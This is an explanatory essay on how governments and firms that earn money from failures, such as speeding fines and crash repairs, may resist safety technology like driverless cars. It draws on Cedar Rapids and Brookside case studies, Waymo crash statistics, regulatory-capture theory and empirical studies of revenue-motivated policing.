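# How institutions come to depend on the failures that AI safety would remove

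## What it means to depend on failures

Many governments and firms earn money when something goes wrong. Cities fine drivers who speed, and body shops charge to repair crashed cars. Artificial intelligence (AI) that prevents such failures also removes that income. One economic theory predicts that institutions that depend on the income will resist the change, and that where they help write the rules, the rules may come to protect the failures.

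Cedar Rapids, Iowa, pays part of its police force out of traffic fines, most for speeding. It installed automated cameras in 2010, several on a curve of Interstate 380 downtown. The city budgeted for $7.21 million from the cameras in the fiscal year that began in July 2024, according to The Gazette's *What’s next for Cedar Rapids, other cities with traffic cameras turned off?* Of that, $5.48 million paid for 41 police officers. The rest covered collection costs and the camera vendor, which takes $18 of every speeding fine paid.

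Suppose drivers in Cedar Rapids stopped speeding, because they had learned where the cameras were or because software drove for them. The roads would be safer, but the police budget would lose most of the money that pays 41 officers. The city could cut those jobs, raise a tax, look for other offences to fine, or try to keep things as they were.

Human drivers never forced the city to make that choice. Citations from one northbound camera on the interstate fell by more than a third, from 70,310 in 2020 to 45,342 in 2023. But several other cameras issued more citations than before, and the city's total fell only about 5%, from 170,253 to 161,276. People adjust slowly and unevenly, which is probably part of why fines are steady enough to pay for staff. Some cities do plan for a decline. Alexandria, Virginia, included $2.0 million in speed-camera fines in its fiscal 2026 budget. According to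 the budget paper from the City of Alexandria (2025), the money helped balance the budget but should shrink as more drivers comply. Cars that never speed would make the decline much steeper.

### The terms

*Revenue from failures* is income that an institution receives because an offence, error or accident occurred. The money for the 41 posts in Cedar Rapids fits this definition because it rises and falls with the number of offences. A police officer's salary doesn't fit if it is paid from property tax, even though the officer deals with crime all day, because the amount doesn't depend on how many offences occur.

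An institution *depends* on failures when losing the revenue from them would force it to cut spending or find other income. The usual measure is the share of the budget that comes from failures, which varies widely. Baltimore expects fines and forfeits to bring in $36.8 million, or 1.3% of its general fund, in the coming fiscal year, according to WCBM's *Baltimore to relocate some traffic cameras*. Marketplace's *When speed traps keep a city budget afloat* (2015) found that tickets brought in more than $300,000 in 2013, or 93% of town revenue, in Campo, Colorado, which had 107 people and no local sales tax.

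A program can depend wholly on fines that make up only a small share of its city's revenue, so the city-wide share can hide that dependence. The Tax Policy Center describes public defender offices and training programs that may come to need money from speeding tickets to operate day to day, an arrangement sometimes called the "broken budget model".

Revenue from failures can also create dependence, as it did in Brookside, Alabama, a town of 1,253 people beside an interstate. Archibald, Remkus and colleagues reported that in 2018 Brookside had one full-time police officer and took in $82,467 in fines, about 14% of its income. By 2020 fines and forfeitures had reached $610,000 out of total revenue of $1,233,469, according to Reason's *A Tiny Alabama Town Is Growing Its Police Force by Fining Everybody* (2022). Police spending rose from $79,000 to $524,000 over the same two years, according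 to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Police In This Tiny Alabama Town Suck Drivers Into Legal ‘Black Hole’*. The extra police spending equals about 84% of the extra fines and forfeitures. In 2018 the town could have managed without its ticket money, with some discomfort, but by 2020 it had built a police force it could not otherwise pay for. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *FFJC Op-Ed in CNN* (2022) called this kind of reliance "an implicit bet against public safety". The center campaigns against such fines, but the phrase fairly describes the budget, since the town loses revenue if offences fall.

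*Resistance* is action to block, delay, weaken or evade a reform, such as lobbying, litigation or lax enforcement. Losing money from a reform or complaining about it in a budget hearing is not by itself resistance.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve a special interest, usually the industry it regulates, instead of the public. In Iowa, the state's Department of Transportation decides which traffic cameras a city may run. It would be captured if it approved cameras to please city treasurers or the camera vendor. In 2024 it did roughly the opposite and turned off most of the fixed cameras.

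### Three ways of earning from failure

Some institutions punish failure. A government's income from fines is the number of offences multiplied by the chance of catching each one, the fine, and the share of offenders who pay. (In Cedar Rapids, drivers had paid only about 60% of the citations issued since 2019.) The government has some control over the last three, and its enforcement also affects the number of offences. So when drivers slow down, it has room to make up the loss. WCBM reports that Baltimore projects a $4.5 million fall in camera revenue and plans to move cameras around the city to counter falling citations and steady the income, though city officials insist that safety drives enforcement.

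Others insure against failure or repair the damage, and these two businesses have different interests. A body shop earns nothing from a crash that never happens. An insurer collects its premium before the crash and pays out after it, so a sudden drop in crashes raises its profit until premiums fall to match. In the long run, the insurer's business could shrink, since people pay less to insure a smaller risk. A braking system that prevents collisions could therefore reduce the body shop's income this year but raise the insurer's profit for several years.

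Some institutions are paid for their own failures. An online platform that lets through a fraudulent advertisement still collects the advertiser's money, and a hospital may bill for treating a complication that its own surgeons caused. These institutions are often the best placed to prevent the failures, so to keep the income they may only have to spend too little on prevention, whereas a town that wants to keep its speeding fines may have to fight a state legislature.

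### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument that dependence on failures will hold back safer technology is really four claims, and people who make it tend to prove one and assume the others:

1. The institution earns money from failures.
2. The income changes how the institution behaves.
3. The institution resists reforms that would cut the income, and does so because of the income.
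4. The resistance succeeds.

Budgets and accounts can usually settle whether an institution earns from failures. They say little about its conduct, because a concern for safety and a need for money often recommend the same thing. Prairie City, Iowa, a town of about 1,700, put cameras near its schools and on a highway. Its mayor told Iowa Public Radio (2024) that the town had data showing lower speeds, and also that the fines had helped pay for a new library. He may well be right on both counts. Cedar Rapids can make a similar case: its interstate curve had 5.3 crashes a month in the three years before the cameras and has averaged 2.8 since 2019. (Cars and roads changed over that decade too, so the cameras can't take all the credit.)

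Isolating the effect of money on conduct requires a case where raising revenue and protecting safety call for different actions. Brookside comes close. The town reported no serious crimes in 2018, and its fines and forfeitures then rose 640% in two years. Drivers sued in 2022, and in February 2026 the town agreed to a settlement that includes a proposed $1.5 million payout (Alabama Political Reporter, 2026). Wimer (2026), writing for the law firm that represented the drivers, calls it a "policing-for-profit scheme". A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict, but the rise in fines is hard to explain as a response to crime. A more general test is whether conduct changes when a state changes who keeps the fine. Researchers who studied courts in Indiana argued in Fortune (2023) that such a change removes the incentive to maximize revenue, and statistical studies of ticketing have looked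 for similar effects elsewhere.

An institution whose conduct is influenced by revenue still might not fight a reform that would reduce that revenue. It might take the money while it lasts, or it might gain more from the reform than it loses. The second possibility is the main reason to doubt that governments will oppose driverless cars, in which no human is responsible for the driving. Brookings' *Autonomous vehicles will have tremendous impacts on government revenue*, written when Google's test cars had covered only 1.7 million miles, conceded that government "profits from human driving errors" through speeding tickets, drunk-driving penalties and towing fees. But it also noted that governments pay 7% of the cost of vehicle crashes, and estimated that ending those crashes would save taxpayers about $10 billion a year.

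That answer works for government as a whole but not so well for Brookside. Of the 7%, the federal government pays four percentage points, and all the states and localities together pay three. A town that depends on tickets would lose most of its income and get only a small share of the savings. Whether the office that loses the fines comes out ahead matters more than whether government as a whole does.

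Even open resistance doesn't reveal the motive behind it, as Cedar Rapids illustrates. A 2024 state law allowed a camera only where it was necessary and the least restrictive way to deal with a safety problem. The Department of Transportation then approved 11 of 139 requests for fixed cameras across Iowa. Cedar Rapids appealed for two of the cameras it had lost, both on the interstate curve. It argued that they reduced speeding and made crashes less severe on a stretch where it is risky for officers to pull people over. These two cameras also mattered most to the city's revenue. By The Gazette's figures for 2023, they had issued 52,142 of the 64,445 citations from all the rejected cameras in the city, or 81%. The city would have had reason to appeal for these two cameras whether it cared only about crashes or only about money.

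The resistance partly succeeded. Andersen (2025) reported in *Appealed I-380 Cedar Rapids speed cameras to resume enforcement Jan. 1* that the state upheld its denial in May 2025, then reversed itself in October after a hearing. The city won back two cameras, but seven others still could not issue speeding citations, and the camera money in the public safety budget dropped from $7.2 million to $4.4 million in a year. The police department did not say whether those figures were receipts or estimates. Even a complete victory would not have shown capture, because the city won at a formal hearing and may have won because it was right about the curve.

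### Two senses of safer AI

"Safer AI" can mean AI that makes an activity such as driving safer, or AI systems that themselves fail less often. The first can happen without much of the second. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from running its robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, on freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but the state called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety," according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a report for Fortune. A robotaxi can crash far less than a human driver and still make mistakes that few people would make.

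The distinction affects who resists safety improvements. When driving software crashes less than people do, the losers are mostly outsiders, such as body shops and towing firms. When the software becomes more reliable, the company that runs it usually gains. For example, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets after the ban, and it earns no fares from them until they resume. Dependence on failures is therefore a more obvious obstacle to AI that prevents human errors than to AI that makes fewer errors itself, unless someone is paid for the AI's errors.

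Driverless cars already prevent many crashes, according to Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer crashes with any injury than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer) and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer). The rate of crashes with any injury was 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

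Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police-recorded crashes on the kinds of street it uses, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters, and the serious-injury comparison does not use it. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% reduction does not apply to the roads that California closed to Waymo. The analysis also counts crashes regardless of fault and does not count traffic offences, so it is better evidence about the future income of body shops and insurers than about fines.

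The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up about half of those that remain.

Because Waymo is assessing its own safety, an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% below. The first result varied a lot by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The whole estimate is based on 64 driverless crashes. Bryan Reimer, who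 studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a record built up over years may not describe the vehicles on the road today. Still, Waymo and IIHS used quite different methods and their injury estimates are within a percentage point of each other. Both would need to contain a large error for the effect to disappear.

Over the period that IIHS studied, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles, while people in the same places drove about 222 billion, or some 4,400 times as many. At that ratio, no city or body shop can have lost much income to Waymo. Any that opposed driverless cars in those years to protect their revenue did so because they expected to lose money later.

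## Economic theory: when those who earn from failures will resist

The popular version of the theory comes from a talk at South by Southwest in Austin, Texas, on March 14, 2010, where the technology writer Clay Shirky said that "institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Popik's *Institutions will try to preserve the problem* traces the line to a tweet and a news report from that day. Within weeks, Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine had named it in *The Shirky Principle*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

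Kelly also changed the maxim. Shirky wrote that institutions "try" to preserve the problem, while Kelly wrote that they often do so "inadvertently" and, later in the same post, that every entity tends to prolong the problem it is solving. Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle* compares these versions and adds that some institutions do solve their problem, because that pays better. The maxim fits both a company that lobbies against a cure and one that has never heard of the cure. It is not a theory, because it doesn't specify which institutions will resist or what would make them stop. Several economists have tried to work that out.

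### Small groups with large stakes

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the usual starting point, argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to coerce: to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices and hold back substitutes for its product. The last matters most here, because technology that prevents failures is a substitute for the services that deal with them. One of his examples was building unions that used building codes to oppose labor-saving materials.

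The public lets this happen because paying attention takes time and effort. People vote rarely, and on every issue at once, so studying a rule that costs each of them a few dollars isn't worth their time. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and can't win office on the gratitude of voters who never noticed that they were spared the expense.

Stigler took part of this from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), the publication of Chicago's Stigler Center. Olson argued that in a large group, each member benefits from a campaign whether or not he helps, so most people leave it to others. In a small group, one member's stake can be big enough to justify the effort. Suppose a safety measure saves 30,000 residents $100 a year each and costs one police department $450,000. The residents gain $3 million in total, more than six times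 what the department loses, but the department is much more likely to send someone to a hearing on the measure.

Stigler's best evidence came from state limits on the weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with short average hauls had the most to lose. Stigler found lower weight limits in states with short rail hauls, and higher limits where farms had more trucks or the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads' influence was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could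 carry only 7,000.

Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results. More than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he wrote that the results were "not robust". A generally admiring essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses of the article, starting with the charge that Stigler "overclaims". According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now cite it as the classic statement of the idea.

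Stigler thought the smallest industries lacked the resources to take part in politics unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district. This qualification applies closely to towns that depend on ticket revenue. Brookside, the Alabama town that built its police force with money from fines, had that advantage locally because it ran its own police, but it had little influence in the state legislature. By Stigler's reasoning, such a town should get its way on local enforcement but lose when the state gets involved.

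### Why the income is hard to give up

Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) explains why people defend an arrangement that no longer makes them rich. Taxi permits are the standard example. When a city limits the number of taxis, the first permit holders get a windfall. When they sell, the price of the permit includes the extra income a buyer can expect from it, so the buyer earns only a normal return, as Offsetting Behaviour's *No transitional gains traps* (2012) explains. If the city later lifts the limit, the buyer loses what he paid for the permit, even though he never had the windfall. He will fight the change, and it's hard to argue that he deserves the loss.

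Nobody can buy or sell a town's right to collect speeding fines, but something similar can happen through the payroll. An officer who joined Brookside's force as the fines grew presumably earned ordinary police pay and no windfall, but he stood to lose his job if the fines stopped. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986), Tullock saw the same pattern in Alaska's oil money. The state considered handing the money out in cash but paid residents only a little. Much of the rest went into government, which hired more civil servants at higher pay, and Tullock remarked that government agencies are hard to terminate.

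Tullock advised staying out of such traps in the first place. AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) contrasts him with Smith, who was more hopeful and thought a legislature could remove protections slowly, after a long warning. A slow removal may work better for towns than for taxi owners. Kay pointed out in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004) that nobody wants to buy a permit that is certain to lose value. Even a slow phase-out could therefore cost current owners heavily, whereas a town can shrink its police department as officers retire. Driverless cars will probably take years to replace most human drivers, which would give towns some time to prepare, provided they don't rely on fines to pay for more officers in the meantime.

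### A town that counts only part of the harm

Garoupa and Klerman (2002), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government*, asked how a government would enforce the law if it mainly wanted revenue. They concluded that it would be more lax about major crimes than a government that cared about public welfare, but would pursue minor offences, such as parking violations, more aggressively if offenders could afford to pay. The intuition is that a parking ticket usually brings in more than it costs to write, while a murder investigation costs a lot and brings in nothing.

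Similar reasoning applies to technology that prevents offences. Imagine a town with 100,000 traffic violations a year. Police catch 5% of them and fine each offender $150, so the town collects $750,000. Each violation does $50 of harm on average, mostly by raising the risk of a crash. If better car software prevented 60% of the violations, the town would lose 60,000 × 5% × $150, or $450,000 a year, and the public would avoid 60,000 × $50, or $3 million, of harm.

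A town government that gave full weight to the harm would welcome the software. One that counts only a share of the harm, *s*, will oppose it when:

*s* × harm per violation < fine × chance of being caught

Here the right-hand side is $150 × 5%, or $7.50, and the harm is $50, so the town opposes the software if *s* is below 15%. The number of violations that the software removes cancels out of this condition, but it does affect how much the town would spend on a fight. If the town counts 5% of the harm, each lost violation leaves it $5 worse off, or $300,000 a year in total. A campaign that costs more than that isn't worth it.

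Shares below 15% are plausible. By the Brookings estimate, states and localities together pay about 3% of the cost of crashes, so a town that considered only its own budget would be far below 15%. Officials who answer to voters should count more of the harm, because residents suffer many of the crashes. But drivers passing through on an interstate don't vote in the town. If 90% of the harm fell on outsiders and officials ignored it, *s* would be 10%, and the town would still oppose the software.

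The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | The town opposes if it counts less than |
|---|---|
| No change | 15% of the harm |
| A vendor keeps $18 of each fine, as in Cedar Rapids | 13.2% |
| Only 60% of offenders pay, also as in Cedar Rapids | 9% |
| Cameras catch 20% of violations | 60% |
| Each violation does $500 of harm | 1.5% |
| Each violation does $5 of harm | It opposes even if it counts all of the harm |

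The model therefore predicts the most resistance over minor offences that a town catches often. It also predicts that a town can resist even when its fines are well designed. In the standard economic model of law enforcement, the best fine makes the offender's expected penalty equal to the harm, as *Law Enforcement with Rent Dissipation* notes. In this town, that fine would be $1,000. Because the town keeps the money, it would lose $50 for every violation that disappears, and it would oppose the software unless it counted every dollar of the harm.

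The example leaves out several things that would weaken the motive. Fewer violations would save police and court time (though the police may see that as a threat to their jobs). The town could raise another tax or fine the remaining offenders more heavily. Voters might punish officials who seemed to be defending speeding tickets. The example also omits the time drivers save by speeding and the price of the software, so $3 million overstates the public's net gain.

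Above all, the town may have no way to resist, even if it has a strong reason to. It can't easily stop people from buying cars with better software, and cars from elsewhere will drive through anyway, so it might do nothing more than move its cameras.

### Why the winners rarely pay the losers

A fine is a transfer, so the town's loss is not a loss to society. This standard point in the economics of punishment goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Apart from the cost of collection, the town gains what the driver loses, and when violations fall, drivers keep the $450,000 that the town goes without. *Law Enforcement with Rent Dissipation*, however, considers officials who waste resources competing for a share of the fines, which makes fines costly to society. In that case, ending the fines would save those resources too. Unlike a fine, a repair bill pays for labor and parts that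 could have been used elsewhere, so avoiding the repair is a saving for society even though the body shop loses a customer.

The winners gain $3.45 million from the avoided harm and the fines they no longer owe, so they could compensate the town with $450,000 and still be $3 million ahead. Economists call a change like this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

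Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that Tullock's trap exists because it is so hard to make a believable promise of compensation. A state legislature might offer to replace a town's fines with an annual grant, but it cannot bind the next legislature to keep paying, and if the grant ended, the town could not bring back the violations it used to fine.

Buying out the losers faces other obstacles. The winners are hard to identify, since many of them are people who would otherwise have crashed. Taxing winners to pay losers is also unpopular. Voters regularly oppose transfers that would leave them better off, according to Offsetting Behaviour's *Liquor traps* (2013). And a buyout pays the most to whoever collected the most. A grant based on Brookside's 2020 fines would have been more than seven times as large as one based on its 2018 fines, so a town that expected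 a buyout would have a reason to write more tickets beforehand.

Dublin gave new taxi licences to the established operators, who could sell them to newcomers and so recover some of what competition would cost them. Kay thought this ingenious but wrote that it only moderated the problem.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubted that lost income explains much resistance. They found few cases in which economic losers had blocked a major change. The Luddites, for example, were skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, and they fought mechanization and failed. Acemoglu and Robinson also argued that a group powerful enough to block a technology could instead allow it and tax the proceeds, except that the group may lose the power to tax in the process. On this view, groups block change when it threatens their political power.

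Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government. He can pay a cost *C* to keep out a rival with better technology. He stays in power with probability *q* if he blocks the rival and *r* if he doesn't. Holding power is worth *T*, his present profit is *P*, and he could raise *R* by taxing the rival. He blocks when:

(*q* − *r*) × *T* + *P* − *r* × *R* > *C*

If his power is safe either way, *q* and *r* both equal 1, and he blocks only if *P* − *R* is greater than *C*. When the new technology is good enough, taxing it earns him more than his old profit, so he lets it in. Blocking becomes attractive when letting the rival in puts his power at risk.

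Acemoglu and Robinson used this to interpret the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners stood to lose from industry in all four. In Britain and Germany they expected to stay in power and did not try to stop industry, but in the Russian and Habsburg empires they saw it as a threat to their rule. Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of why the countries differed speculative. In their later model, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), elites block development only when they face little political competition and also fear losing power.

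The model assumes that whoever is in power can tax the new technology, but a town often can't. If it has no legal way to tax safer cars or the savings they bring, *R* is close to zero, and it has a reason to resist whenever the fines are worth more than the cost of resisting, even though safer cars are unlikely to threaten its leaders' hold on power. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledged that limits on taxation could matter, though they thought a powerful group could usually lobby for a share of the gains. A town's ability to replace its fines may therefore matter as much as the amount it loses. Campo, the Colorado town that got almost all its revenue from tickets, had no sales tax to fall back on.

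### When the winners have an industry behind them

In Stigler's theory, a concentrated group that would be hurt by a change can still lose if those who would benefit are organized too. In his truck study, farmers who owned trucks opposed the railroads, and states with more of those farmers allowed heavier loads. Vets were the only occupation in his licensing sample with a well-defined set of customers, and states with a lot of livestock, where those customers were strong, licensed vets later. Richard Epstein wrote in the subtitle of his contribution to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) that "Industry Often Comes Second".

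A rival industry can break a trap that seemed to have no exit. Taxi permits were the textbook case of such a trap for decades, until Uber and other ride-sharing firms entered the market without buying out the permit holders. According to Living Economics, by 2015 the market for permits in large American cities was close to collapse, and lenders had foreclosed on many of the loans used to buy permits.

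Even in Shirky's own example, the institution lost. In 2008 an Ontario bus company, Trentway-Wagar, asked the provincial transport board to shut down PickupPal, a carpooling website. The law allowed carpools only between home and work, within one municipality and with the same driver every day. The board sided with the bus company, but the public outcry, helped by high gas prices, led the legislature to make PickupPal legal within weeks. The company lost the rule because it could not keep the dispute quiet.

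Safer cars also have organized supporters. The firms developing them want to sell rides and software, and insurers stand to gain for a time. In most places these firms are far larger than a town police department or a local body shop. The theory therefore predicts that resistance will work best on decisions that these firms ignore, such as where a small town puts its patrol cars.

A victory for the safer industry could lead to a different kind of capture. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accepts that some regulations improve safety but says they can still suppress competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples: large drug companies can more easily afford to prove a drug safe than small ones can, and the banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar argument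 about AI rules and large technology companies.

### What would count against the theory

Nobody can observe *s*, the share of the harm that a town counts. Anyone who wants to save the theory can therefore explain a town's decision afterwards by choosing a suitable value. A fair test has to say in advance which institutions have the most to lose, for instance by their dependence on fines or the share of harm that falls on outsiders. The following findings would then count against the theory or some part of it:

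- **Dependence makes no difference.** Towns that get much of their budget from fines oppose a reform no more often than similar towns that get little.
- **Enforcement ignores money.** Police write the same tickets after a state changes who keeps the fines, or when the town runs short of cash. If Garoupa and Klerman are right, a town in need of money should write more tickets for minor, profitable offences in particular.
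- **Old fines are as easy to give up as new ones.** Tullock's argument implies that a town will fight harder to keep a camera that already pays for staff than to obtain one it has never had.
- **Secure compensation changes nothing.** A town that keeps fighting after it has a reliable replacement for the money is probably defending something else, such as road safety or its own authority.
- **Scattered winners usually prevail without help.** This would leave the motive intact but undermine Stigler and Olson on who wins.

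A lack of open resistance is weaker evidence than any of these. While driverless cars are still rare, a town may stay quiet because it doesn't mind losing the fines, or because it hasn't yet lost any.

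## Statistical studies of fines and policing

Whether income from fines changes how police enforce the law is by far the most tested link in the argument. Most researchers found that police enforce more when there is money to be gained, but they disagree about how strong the effect is. Some also found that the extra tickets prevented crashes.

### How many places rely on fines

Local governments in the United States collected $8.3 billion in fines and forfeitures in 2022, only 0.38% of their general revenue, according to the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. But a few places depend on them. In 2019 Governing, a magazine about state and local government, found at least 583 cities and towns that got 10% or more of their general fund from fines and forfeitures, as Sibilla (2019) reported in *Nearly 600 Towns Get 10% Of Their Budgets*. Eighty of them got more than half of their general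 fund this way.

*Taxation by Citation*, a newer Reason Foundation study by Nastasi, Reynolds-Tanner and colleagues, used audited accounts for fiscal 2023. It found 275 local governments, 238 of them cities, that collected fines equal to more than 10% of their general revenue. In 44 of the 275, the share was above 50%. Louisiana had 57 of the 238 cities.

Dependence on fines probably didn't fall by half in four years, since total fines fell by only about 8% between 2019 and 2022. Governing worked state by state from whatever accounts it could find, and the Reason Foundation warns that its own coverage is patchy too. Governing divided fines by the general fund, while the foundation divided them by an accounting category that excludes fines, so a city's percentage can exceed 100% (13 cities were at or above 100%). That smaller denominator should raise the newer count, so gaps in the accounts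 may explain much of the drop.

A town that gets a large share of its revenue from fines doesn't always urgently need the money. Henderson, Louisiana, a town of about 1,800 people beside Interstate 10, got 42% of its total revenue from fines in fiscal 2023. Its mayor defended the tickets in 2019 by saying that the town had few other resources. But according to the Reason Foundation, by 2023 the town had $3.4 million in unassigned reserves, more than two years' worth of fines.

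Fines matter more to police departments than the city-wide figures suggest. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) reports that in 2012 fines and forfeitures equalled 15% of operating costs in the average department, and nearly a third in one department in ten.

### Tickets after a budget shortfall

If a county's finances get worse but driving there does not, an increase in tickets suggests that the police are raising money. *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) looks for such increases in annual records from 96 North Carolina counties for 1990 to 2003. Counties issued significantly more tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose.

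People often misquote the size of this effect. Garrett and Wagner wrote that a 10% worsening in negative revenue growth brings "a 6.4 percent increase in the growth rate of traffic tickets." The Reason Foundation reports this as 6.4% more tickets. In a county that wrote 10,000 tickets last year, where revenue is falling by 5% a year and tickets are growing by 3%, a 5.5% fall in revenue would instead raise ticket growth to about 3.2%. That is around 19 extra tickets, while the misquoted version implies more than 600. The effect looks small partly because revenue growth changes by only half a percentage point.

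The lopsided pattern, in which counties add tickets in bad years and keep them in good ones, matters more for the theory than the size of the effect. It fits Tullock's argument that people defend income once they have come to count on it, but it could also arise if officers simply get used to writing more tickets. According to the Reason Foundation's review, Su found the same pattern in California counties between 2004 and 2015.

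The main weakness of the North Carolina study is that hard times may change how people drive. If a local slump led to more speeding, tickets would rise even if no official cared about the money.

In Massachusetts, a 1980 measure called Proposition 2½ limits how much a town can raise in property tax unless its voters approve more in a referendum. Towns also keep half of the money from traffic fines. Makowsky and Stratmann (2009), in *Political Economy at Any Speed*, examined two months of speeding stops from 2001 in 350 municipalities. Where voters had recently rejected a tax increase, or where there was little property to tax, officers were more likely to issue a fine instead of a warning, and the fines were larger. All of these drivers had already been caught speeding, so a general change in driving can't easily explain why some were fined and others were only warned.

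Officers in towns that had lost a tax referendum were hardest on out-of-town drivers. This fits the idea that a town gives little weight to people who can't vote in it. However, two months is a short period, and towns that reject taxes may differ from others in ways that also affect policing. For example, their voters might also like strict treatment of outsiders.

Federal investigators found that officials in Ferguson, Missouri, had pressed their police for revenue. *Fiscal Pressures and Discriminatory Policing* (Harris, Ash and Fagan, 2020) covers traffic stops in the same state from 2001 to 2012. When local budgets fell short, officers gave more tickets to White drivers, according to an account in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. Records of stops can't show whether officials asked for the extra tickets or officers wrote them unprompted.

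### When the police can keep the money

A better test compares places that have the same revenue shortfall but keep different shares of ticket revenue. *Does revenue-motivated policing alter who receives traffic citations?* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) does this in Indiana. A city with its own court keeps 25% of the court-costs fee on a typical ticket, and a city without one keeps 3%. Some places also let drivers pay about $200 to keep a ticket off their record, and the city gets all of it. When property tax revenue fell unexpectedly, only cities with their own courts increased traffic enforcement. Judges also pursued unpaid tickets more aggressively when the city needed money.

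This is some of the clearest evidence that the money itself matters, since a shortfall alone did not produce more tickets. However, a city may have set up a court because it already wanted the fines. The same doubt applies to *Municipal Reliance on Fine and Fee Revenues* (Mughan, 2020), a national comparison of 7,609 cities in 43 states. Cities with municipal courts collected 62% to 98% more in fines and forfeitures than similar cities without them. Among cities of fewer than 7,000 people, those with courts collected more than twice as much.

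Police can also seize cash and cars they suspect are linked to crime, a practice called civil asset forfeiture. Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok used records of 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments between 2002 and 2012. In 31 of the 36 states in the data, police could keep at least half of what they seized. The researchers tested whether local deficits affected arrests differently in those states than in the other five.

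Deficits had a different effect on drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people depending on whether police could keep the proceeds of seizures, but this made no difference for White people. Makowsky and colleagues conclude that arrests rise with deficits where police can keep the proceeds, but their coefficients for Black people suggest that arrests stay roughly level there and fall elsewhere. In the five states where police can't keep the proceeds, a deficit equal to 10% of local spending is associated with roughly 12% fewer drug arrests of Black people. In the other 31, the two relevant coefficients almost cancel out, so the arrest rate barely changes. A deficit probably forces a department to cut staff and overtime, and the prospect of seizures seems to keep those cuts from reducing drug arrests. That is still a response to money, but not the large increase in arrests that the phrase "policing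 for profit" suggests.

The comparison also depends heavily on the five states, which supply only 11% of the observations. Makowsky and colleagues found no significant effect on drug arrests when all races were combined. A federal program also lets local police get around strict state laws by sharing seizures with federal agencies, which makes the two groups of states less distinct.

In Missouri and Indiana the extra tickets went mainly to White drivers, and in Indiana to wealthier ones, while the forfeiture study found the effect among Black and Hispanic people. A search for revenue could produce both patterns. A ticket brings in money only if the driver can pay it. Seizures depend more on how easily police can make an arrest, and Makowsky and colleagues point out that street dealers, who are more often Black, are easier to catch than dealers who sell to friends at home.

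### Crimes that go unsolved

Officers who spend time writing tickets have less time for other work. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2018) tests whether cities that rely on fines solve fewer crimes. It matches the 2007 and 2012 accounts of 5,935 municipalities with FBI data on clearance rates, the share of crimes for which police identified a culprit. Fine money usually goes to the city rather than directly to the police, but the city appoints the police chief and helps set the department's budget, so the chief has reason to care about fine revenue.

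Goldstein and colleagues found that cities with more of their revenue from fines solved fewer violent crimes. The size of the difference varies greatly with the method. One method compared cities within the same county. Another used an instrumental variable, which affects how much a city relies on fines but should not otherwise affect crime-solving. They used average commuting time, since longer commutes give police more drivers to fine. In an earlier draft, they had used the boom in shale oil and gas, which gave some local governments a windfall and reduced their need for fines.

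| Method | Change in violent crimes solved | Change in property crimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in the same county (published version) | −0.18 points | No clear change |
| Cities in the same county (earlier draft) | −0.31 points | No clear change |
| Shale boom (earlier draft) | −3.7 points | No clear change |
| Commuting time (published version) | −6.1 points | −8.4 points |

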